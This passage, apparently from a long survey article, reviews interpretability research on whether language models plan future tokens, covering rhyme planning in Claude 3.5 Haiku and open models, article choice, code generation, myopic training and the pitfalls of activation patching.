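|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than answering zero. Linear probes also recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer of the ordinary models. Here the probes can't have computed the sine themselves, because it has almost no linear relation to the number.

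In the first row, the model needs the sum only 1% of the time, so the chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The model still learned to compute the sine every time.

### How much does preparation help with real text?

The gap was much smaller for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. They measured cross-entropy, whose exponential is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

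| Model | Cross-entropy | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 | 206 |

Earlier context reduces the error by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore gets about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context, using breadcrumbs alone.

Another test measured how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up to prepare for later tokens. The researchers trained a new model that took its vectors for earlier tokens from the finished ordinary model, so it could devote all its own computation to the next token. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model evidently gives up very little.

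When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. However, they fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models instead of training new ones from scratch, so some of the gap may reflect how well each model adapted to the new training method. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the comparison could not measure preparation over longer distances.

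Pre-caching also depends on the task. Among GPT-2-sized models trained to multiply, the ordinary model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit number 99% of the time, and the myopic one 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, presumably because it could calculate at those positions, where it had nothing difficult to predict. The same padding reduced the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

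A small myopia gap doesn't rule out planning, because a plan can be useful immediately. A representation of *accountant* that makes a model write *an* helps with the next token, so Wu and colleagues would count it as a breadcrumb, although Hanna and Ameisen count it as part of a plan. A model can also pre-cache without planning, since a sine it stores for later is not a future output. To test whether a model plans a particular word, researchers have to find the model's representation of that word and change it.

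### "Rabbit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

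To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It works like the transcoders described earlier, except that each feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. They built a feature circuit, which they call an attribution graph, by working back from the word "rabbit" to the features that had made it likely.

An important part of the circuit was at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two words that fit the sound, "rabbit" and "habit". Several words later, the "rabbit" feature contributed to features that make the model write "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning coming together just before the last word.

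The model seems to represent a word it is going to write in much the same way as a word it has read, rather than with special planning features. The "green" feature that the researchers used in later tests came from another poem, where it had the same role, but it also responds to "green" in many other contexts, even when the word is misspelled.

### Changing the word changes the line

The researchers tested this circuit in Claude by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and adding the one for "green". This made "green" much more likely as the last word. Making the same change at any other token had no effect. This is a useful control because a general push towards "green" should have worked from other positions too.

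The planned word also affected the words before it. When the researchers traced the word "like" in the second line, they found that the same "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which prepare for phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model choose words that led to "habit" instead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, quote the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line drops the comparison and has a different structure that leads naturally to "habit".

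To test how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. If they tried both words once in every poem, that is 35 successes in 50 attempts.

One of these poems begins with a line about the moon's gentle light. Without intervention, the model rhymes it with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When "green" is injected, it writes "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when "rabbit" is injected, it writes "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with the first, so the injected word overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line ending in that word.

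The model usually put the injected word at the end of the line. If the injection had only changed the topic to rabbits, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line, so the model seems to have been aiming for a particular last word. In one published example, however, a line with "rabbit" injected ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. It isn't clear whether such lines count towards the 70%.

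The injections show that a word feature at the line break can control the whole line, but a model might respond to an artificial feature that it would never have used by itself. Suppressing "rabbit" avoids this problem because the model had computed that feature on its own, and suppressing it changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Together, the two experiments are evidence of both forward and backward planning, the two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen later set out.

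### What the couplets establish

In this couplet, Claude had chosen a likely last word for the second line before writing the line's first word. It also had an alternative available, much as Leela represents two promising sequences of moves in some chess positions. But nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude drafted a line for each word and compared them. "Rabbit" may have been the stronger candidate just because the first line mentions a carrot. The evidence for planning is therefore incomplete by the definition Bush and colleagues use for Sokoban agents, which requires a planner to evaluate consequences.

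Rhyme is also unusually well suited to this kind of study because few words fit, the poem's form determines where the planned word will go, and the line break gives the model an obvious place to prepare. The plan covers only one line, and a model that prepares a rhyme six words ahead may do nothing comparable when it writes an argument or a computer program. Researchers would also find it much harder to guess what a plan in those kinds of writing is about.

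Even in poems, the researchers found features for planned words only about half the time. In the other cases, either the transcoder missed the features or Claude didn't choose a word in advance, and the results don't show which.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that reveal only a small fraction of what the model does. Like other transcoder circuits, theirs leave out parts of the computation, including how features influence attention. They describe their examples as existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in the cases shown but may not operate elsewhere.

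Some of their intervention results are also less informative than they look. The method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some effects on features before that layer are bound to match the circuit's predictions. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. The rhyme results are strong by this standard because they include whole lines of text as well as the activity of other features.

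Maar and colleagues object that the findings rest on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outside researchers can't examine. They have since run related rhyme experiments on open models, as have Hanna and Ameisen.

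## How widespread is this planning across language models?

The couplet experiments tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, and results from open models differ on whether other models also plan ahead. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism and report it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses rhyme information stored at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found nothing comparable in four small models.

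Part of the disagreement comes from how far ahead each study asked the models to plan. The shortest distance is one word.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose *a* or *an* before it writes the noun. English uses *a* much more often than *an*, so a model that ignored the noun would do best by always writing *a*, as the two smallest models did. The 4B and 8B models chose *an* correctly more often, and the 14B model got more than 80% of the *an* cases right.

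The smaller models could often identify the word they were heading for. In a second task, the model is given a sentence in which 4 of 5 dogs leave, and it has to continue "Now there" with *is* or *are*. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they still wrote that there "are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, the feature circuit for the accountant sentence has these steps, all at the word *is*:

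1. Features for *accountant* become active. They are ordinary features for the word, as "rabbit" was in Claude.
2. They activate features that make the model more likely to write *accountant*, including one for words that begin with "acc".
3. These activate features that promote *an* over *a*.

The model then writes *an*, followed by *accountant*.

To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active at *is* and either promote the planned word or its beginning, or have that word appear in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

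Ablating the planning features made the correct article less likely in *an* sentences, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect in *a* sentences, presumably because *a* is the default and doesn't depend on the planned noun. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism. When they wrongly chose *a*, far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose *an*.

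Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the *accountant* feature pushes the model directly towards *an* because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those for *an*. A model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is a less plausible explanation for the dog sentences. Results were weaker for the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, where the planning features responded to the English word for the noun. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so such a feature doesn't indicate which article to use.

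Smaller models can also look one word ahead, at least sometimes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They found a direction in the models' word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. In the Llama model, this direction correctly classified all 41 test words with misleading spellings, such as *hour* and *university*.

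They then trained a linear map with matrix $W$ to predict the coming noun from the activation $h$ at which the model chooses the article. In late layers, the right noun was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time. The map also let them translate the sound direction back to the earlier position, as $s = W^\top d$, scaled to length 1. To make the model expect the other kind of sound, they replaced the activation's component along $s$:

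$$h' = h - (h^\top s)\,s + \alpha s$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average component in sentences with the other article. At the best layers, this switched 84 to 90% of the article choices.

This result doesn't contradict the failures of the smallest Qwen-3 models. Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the model had already predicted both the article and the noun correctly, so they show that small models can use the upcoming noun but don't measure how reliably they do. The steering may also act partly on the article itself, since $\alpha$ comes from sentences that differ in both article and noun. Freezing the other features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help separate the two effects.

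Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns such as *eye* and *heart*, they steered the model from one answer towards the other at the question mark. This changed both the answers and the articles before them. The same caution applies, because questions about eyes and hearts also lead to different articles. Still, three studies with different methods found that models often use the upcoming noun to choose an article, so this is the best-supported kind of planning in open language models.

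### Qwen-3 finds rhymes without preparing for them

Rhyming requires a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as *craze* and *page*.

The feature circuits suggest that the rhyme has little influence on how the larger models write most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend to the end of the first line. The model copies forward features from there that represent the sound to match, such as "-ayed", and these help it select a word such as *laid*.

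To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line of a couplet by −3. They also added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features help determine a word that comes a line later.

The words in between also changed, but this alone doesn't show that they set up the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had set up that rhyme, the model should have been more likely to complete it with a word that rhymed. It was equally likely to do so in both lines. When they stopped steering, the model ended the steered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. By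 their definition, Qwen-3 shows forward planning in couplets but little backward planning.

There were exceptions in a small minority of couplets. For example, the 14B model sometimes had a feature for *night* active before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used features of this kind to steer the models in 100 short story texts. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream", but the effect depended heavily on the steering strength.

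### Where does the model look up the rhyme?

When a model reaches the end of the second line, it could look back at the last word of the first line to find a rhyme. It could also use information it stored at the line break, as Claude seems to do. Ma and Rui compared these possibilities in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Their probes could predict the final rhyming word from the activation at the line break. To check whether other positions worked as well, they also tested the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, the line break's accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the other two families, the advantage was clearly above zero in the largest model but not in the small ones.

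They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word. For example, one line ends in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the first line, inserted activations from the second, and counted how often the next line rhymed with *fear*. These are the rates when they replaced the activations in all layers at once:

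| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies substantially on the information at the line break. In a layer-by-layer test, patching its line break redirected the rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of lines, with rates ranging from 40 to 90% across pairs. Around layer 30, the last word loses most of its influence just as the line break gains influence.

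Ma and Rui traced this handover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, then patched the top few together. Patching three or fewer heads did almost nothing, but patching five redirected 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter version, they changed only what the heads had read from the last word. The same five heads then redirected 57% of the rhymes, about nine tenths of the 63% redirected by replacing everything at the line break. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

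In the other 13 models, information about the rhyme evidently reaches the line break, but the models make little or no use of it there. From a probe alone, the largest models in all three families would have seemed to work the same way.

The result for Gemma-3-27B is still weaker evidence of planning than what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. At the line break, the model may represent only the sound to match, such as "-ight", without having chosen between *night* and *light*. The experiment also did not test whether the model uses the earlier words of the line to prepare for the rhyme. A model could still plan even if its line break had no effect on the rhyme, because early in the new line it could retrieve the sound from the last word of the previous line and prepare for the rhyme from there.

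### Do lines suit their rhymes?

The rhyme experiments by Maar and colleagues address this question in the same 23 models. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ick" or "-ain", and computed steering vectors from the average activations $\bar h$ at the end of first lines in each family:

$$s_{\text{ick}\to\text{ain}} = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{ain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ick}})$$

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and kept the layer and position that worked best for each pair of families. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, usually when applied at an early layer. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B. This agrees with the patching results for the models that both studies tested.

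Maar and colleagues take the success at the last word as evidence of forward planning. A simpler explanation is that adding a vector there in an early layer makes the model treat *sick* as if it were *pain*. Any method of rhyming would then produce the new rhyme, even one that starts looking for a word only when the line is nearly finished.

Their regeneration test is better evidence. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and gave the rest of that line to the model without the first line. For example, the model had originally completed "And stood for years, enduring every" with *trick*. Without the first line, only the words of the second line can make an "-ick" ending more likely. All 23 models produced the right rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other families appeared.

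Some of this could come from the topic. A first line about night tends to lead to a second line about darkness, which *light* would suit even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme. However, regeneration worked nearly as well for second lines that the model wrote under steering. These followed first lines written for a different rhyme, so a shared topic can't easily explain the match. In the example above, steering towards "-ain" changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

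A difference in the sensitivity of the two tests could explain why this result seems to conflict with the negative result for Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still look up a rhyme there even if the second line fitted that rhyme poorly. Removing the first line makes even weak preparation for the rhyme visible.

The preparation may also cover only the last few words. In Gemma2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the first line into the second. In four couplets, patching these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect at a chosen point near the middle of the line. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. A model that works this way could set up "in the night" or "sun and rain" without choosing the rhyme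 at the start of the line.

### Early commitment in small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, proposed that small transformers follow a pattern called prolepsis, in which the model settles on an answer early, particular attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it.

The evidence on rhyme came from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin gave the models four-line poems that stopped just before the final word, suppressed the transcoder features for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different word. In one poem, the natural final word rhymed with *about*, and the injected word was *around*. The injection raised the probability of *around* in Gemma from roughly one in 20 million to 46%, but only when applied at the last token of the prompt.

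The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Claude's planning site. A July 2026 revision corrected the claim, because the intervention works right next to the rhyme in these models but a whole line earlier in Claude. Pushing a model towards a word immediately before it writes that word doesn't demonstrate planning.

The evidence for irrevocable commitment came mostly from factual questions. In Llama, Jacopin replaced the activations at the subject of a sentence with those for another subject, four layers at a time. Replacing them in the first four layers changed the answer in 22.5% of cases, while replacing them in the last four changed it in none of 596. Jacopin concludes that the model has settled on its answer by layer 12. But by then the model may have copied the information it needs to the end of the prompt. Changing the original would then have no effect, even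 if later layers could still correct the answer. Late correction does occur in at least one transformer, Leela, whose last layers often replace the move that earlier layers favored.

Jacopin also suggested that commitment needs more than 16 layers, because Gemma, which has 26, rhymes more reliably than Llama, which has 16. The revised paper treats this as a hypothesis, and the two models differ in many other ways.

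The follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, gave small models a fairer chance to plan. Jacopin injected the new word at the line break before the fourth line and cut the poem off there, so the model had to write the whole line. In one set of tests on Gemma, the model began the line with the injected word in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still rhymes with *about*.

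This might only mean that the chosen features were the wrong ones, since the features that make a model write a word may not be the ones that represent a plan to write it later. Jacopin therefore also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a redirection rate of 1.4%. This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't store its rhyme at the line break, but the replacement left the last word of the third line untouched, so the model could still look up the rhyme there.

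### Planning in code

Gemma 2 2B does meet one definition of planning when it writes computer programs. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation vector as a combination of a few active features. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature promotes that later token.
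- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and the later token no longer appears.

The model is improvising if a feature affects the later token only when the model writes that token. By these criteria, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for *habit* mattered only at the last word.

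The researchers then examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. One problem asks for a function that sorts pairs by their second value. Python counts from zero, so the solution must contain a 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma several tokens before the 1. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket where the comma should have been and never specified how to sort. This resembles the choice between *a* and *an*, because the comma is useful only if something follows it.

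Another of their examples is less convincing. The problem asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains $(n+2)$. Suppressing a feature for "2" made the model write a different program that failed. However, the earliest such feature was in the first layer at the word "find", apparently before the words that name the tetrahedral number. A language model's activations at one word can't depend on later words, so the feature can't represent a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing it may have disturbed something more general. The two criteria can therefore classify a feature as planning before any plan exists.

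### Why do the studies reach different verdicts?

| Study | Models | Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | *a* or *an* | Transcoder features, ablation and boosting | Reliable at 14B, weaker at 4B and 8B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Couplets | Steering rhyme features | Rhyme changes, little sign of preparation |
| Kim and Lee | Three models, 1B–3B | *a* or *an* | Linear map and steering | Coming noun affects the article |
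| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Couplets and questions | Steering and regeneration | Some planning in all models |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Couplets | Probes and patching | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
| Jacopin, prolepsis | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Last word of a poem, factual recall | Transcoder features and patching | Rhyme changes only next to the final word |
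| Jacopin, follow-up | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Last line of a poem | Transcoder features and patching | Line break doesn't control the rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One couplet, 60 programs | Suppressing features | Improvises the couplet, plans in 13 programs |

Studies sometimes agree on the data and differ only in how they define planning. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui both tested Qwen3-32B and could redirect its rhymes by intervening at the last word, but not to any great extent at the line break. The first group counts this as planning, while the second concludes that the model keeps consulting the rhyme word and forms no planning site. Settling the disagreement would require knowing whether the model prepares for its rhyme, which the location of the intervention doesn't determine.

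Planning also depends on the task. Only one or two tokens depend on the choice between *a* and *an*, whereas a planned rhyme has to influence a whole line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast in models trained on artificial tasks. When the task was to follow a grammar, the activations before an answer mostly contained information about its first few tokens, but when it was to find a path, they also contained a good deal about later ones. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for tasks that are common or important enough in training. If so, a result on rhymes is weak evidence about whether the same model plans a program or an argument.

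Models differ even when tested on the same task with the same method. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, does not. Nobody has identified which feature of Gemma's design or training causes this difference.

### Does planning increase with scale?

Within a model family, larger models usually do better on these tests. Larger Qwen-3 models choose *an* more reliably, and steering their rhyme features works better. Rhyme information at the line break is also easier to decode in larger models. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that preparation for later tokens contributes more in larger models.

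Hanna and Ameisen suggest that learning to plan takes a lot of capacity, because a model has to represent the later word and also learn how each kind of context should adapt to it. Most words are predictable without planning, so a small model improves more by using its limited capacity for simpler patterns. A larger model has capacity left for the remaining cases.

But a larger model's better score does not necessarily mean that it plans more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined which features make later tokens decodable in Gemma 2. Features that training developed to help at later positions contributed less than features that help predict the immediate next token. Much of what a probe finds may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next token, and larger models may simply produce more of this by-product.

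Larger models also do not seem to search much deeper than small ones. On the star-shaped graphs of Xu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-7B handled more branches than a small transformer trained from scratch, but both failed at a depth of four steps.

### Training on given text and training on one's own

Language models are usually trained with teacher forcing, which means they are given the true text so far, whatever they predicted. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how this can prevent a model from learning to plan.

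Suppose a star-shaped graph has five branches, each five nodes long, and the model must write out the branch that leads to a given target. Only the first node requires look-ahead. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes before it predicts each new one, so it can get the other four right by following the connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to work back from the target, and the signal from the first node is too little to teach the whole method at once. On a new graph, the model picks a branch at random, follows it correctly, and reaches the target one time in five.

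More training examples don't solve this, because the cheat works on all of them. Changing what the model has to predict may help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses training a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. It proves that a simplified transformer trained this way can learn a way of reasoning backwards from the goal that it does not learn from next-token training.

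In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. If it writes *a* when it needed *an*, it must find another noun or make a grammatical error, and the result can affect the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training puts more pressure on a model to plan, but they didn't test this.

The available evidence is indirect. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, scored higher than base models on measures of planning. But the tuned models also rhymed better, and all the study's rhyme measures tended to rise together. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The base model also planned, though sometimes towards a wrong target. On the tetrahedral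 problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right answer. Tuning seems to have improved the choice of target rather than created the ability to plan, although the 13 planning problems may also have been harder. Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning often includes training on given answers.

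*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The trained models became worse at predicting ordinary text, and their long answers to the same prompt consistently shared certain passages. These passages could serve as a blueprint for the rest of the answer. But a model whose output had become more predictable would also repeat passages across answers, even if it didn't represent them in advance.

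Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's choices without teaching it to search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied language models trained this way to play noughts and crosses. In one game, the strongest version wrote out a conditional plan and then made the best move, although it misstated the number of pieces on the board. The study's interpretation is that the model used helpful features in the prompt rather than searching over an accurate internal board. If a model can write before it answers, rewards may also teach it to write out its plan, which would reduce the need for latent planning.

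A direct test would train two copies of the same base model, one by reinforcement learning and the other on given text, until both performed equally well. The article and regeneration experiments could then show whether the copy trained by reinforcement learning prepares more for the words it has yet to write.

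## Is looking inside more reliable than judging planning from behaviour?

Guez and colleagues called the DRC agent a planner because it behaved like one. Bush and colleagues called it a planner only after they had decoded its routes and checked that changing them changed its moves. These two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and either standard can lead to a wrong one.

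### What behaviour can show

Most behavioural tests for planning measure one of three things:

| Test | What a pass shows | How an agent could pass without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new problems | The agent hasn't memorised its answers | Its heuristics work on many problems |
| Gain from extra computation | The network hadn't finished something useful | Information about distant walls takes time to arrive |
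| Adaptation to changes | The agent uses current information | It reads the board afresh before every step |

A very simple agent could pass all three. Suppose each open square of a maze stores a number. The exit's number is always 0, and the others start high. At each tick, every square except the exit changes its number to one more than the smallest number next to it. Each number settles at that square's distance to the exit, and the agent always steps to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. It can solve unfamiliar mazes, does better in large mazes when given more ticks, and walks around a new wall once the numbers have adjusted.

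This agent never forms a sequence of actions, so it has no plan by the definition Bush and colleagues use, although some people would call the calculation itself planning. It might behave just like the DRC agent, but its internal state would differ. A distance map has a meaningful number on every open square, while the DRC agent's internal state marks the squares it is going to use with arrows and the others with *never*.

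Behavioural tests can also miss planning. Late in training, the DRC agent gained less from added thinking time on medium levels, so a test based on this gain would give the more experienced agent a lower score for planning.

On the other hand, behavioural tests don't require anyone to guess how a network stores its plans, and outsiders can run them on closed models.

### What an internal test needs

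The Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues had the four things an internal test for planning needs: a guess at what the plan is about, a place in the network to look for it, a baseline, and an intervention that shows whether the network uses what the probe finds.

A good baseline rules out a specific alternative explanation. For example, a language model's activations might always contain some information about words several tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* tested this by training probes on ordinary text. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from token frequency. The final word of a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than this baseline. So the rhyme information there is specific to the task, although it could still be a by-product of attention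 to the previous word.

Internal tests can go wrong in at least three ways even when the experimenters do all this:

- **The information is present but unused.** Probes found rhyme information at the line break in models whose rhymes hardly changed when the researchers replaced it.
- **The network uses the plan but overrules it.** Leela's look-ahead supports the mating queen capture, and Leela retreats the queen instead.
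- **The test misses the plan.** In Mini PacMan, the kind of probe that had worked in Sokoban found almost nothing, and only a different guess revealed the agent's path.

Interventions can miss things too. *Where's the Plan?* reports that patching Gemma-3-27B's attention heads one at a time revealed none of the five that jointly carry the rhyme. A negative result is therefore only as reliable as the researchers' guess about where and how the model might hold a plan. When a probe finds information, an intervention can test whether the model uses it, but there is no standard follow-up for a plan that nobody thought to look for.

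### When the intervention creates the pathway

An intervention can also make a network respond to something that normally has no influence on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch one direction of an activation vector instead of the whole vector. Researchers often patch a single direction because a concept rarely takes up a whole component. One method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired.

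The paper's toy network simply copies its input $x$. It has three hidden numbers and computes its output from them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ does any work. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Now suppose that an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation for 5, along a direction $v$ that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally:

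$$h' = h + \big(v^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h)\big)\,v, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\ 1,\ 0)$$

The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0), and the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The whole change came through $h_2$, which the network never uses, while $h_3$ still holds 1. From the output, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the input through the network.

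Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in GPT-2. In one, the model had to supply the name "Mary" at the end of sentences in which John gives her a bottle of milk. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They detect such cases by removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and checking how much of the effect remains. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they argue that patches there are less likely to mislead.

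Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects sound explanations. In the toy network, $h_3$ alone is obviously the right direction. But some combinations of $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel out in the output, so the check treats part of this direction as having no effect. With that part removed, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

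Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in its MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model itself gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They would regard any stronger cases as discoveries about a network's hidden structure. That is reasonable if the question is what a network could compute, but a pathway that only the experimenter activates is no evidence that the network plans.

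Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid the argument over definitions by comparing every trained patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts shift the output in the opposite direction.

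Interventions along trained directions often have larger effects than natural changes to the input. In one small Qwen model that read film reviews, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the size of the natural effect, and most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, trained directions also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

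The comparison can miss a misleading direction. In the toy network, for example, the misleading direction and the whole hidden layer both move the output by 4.

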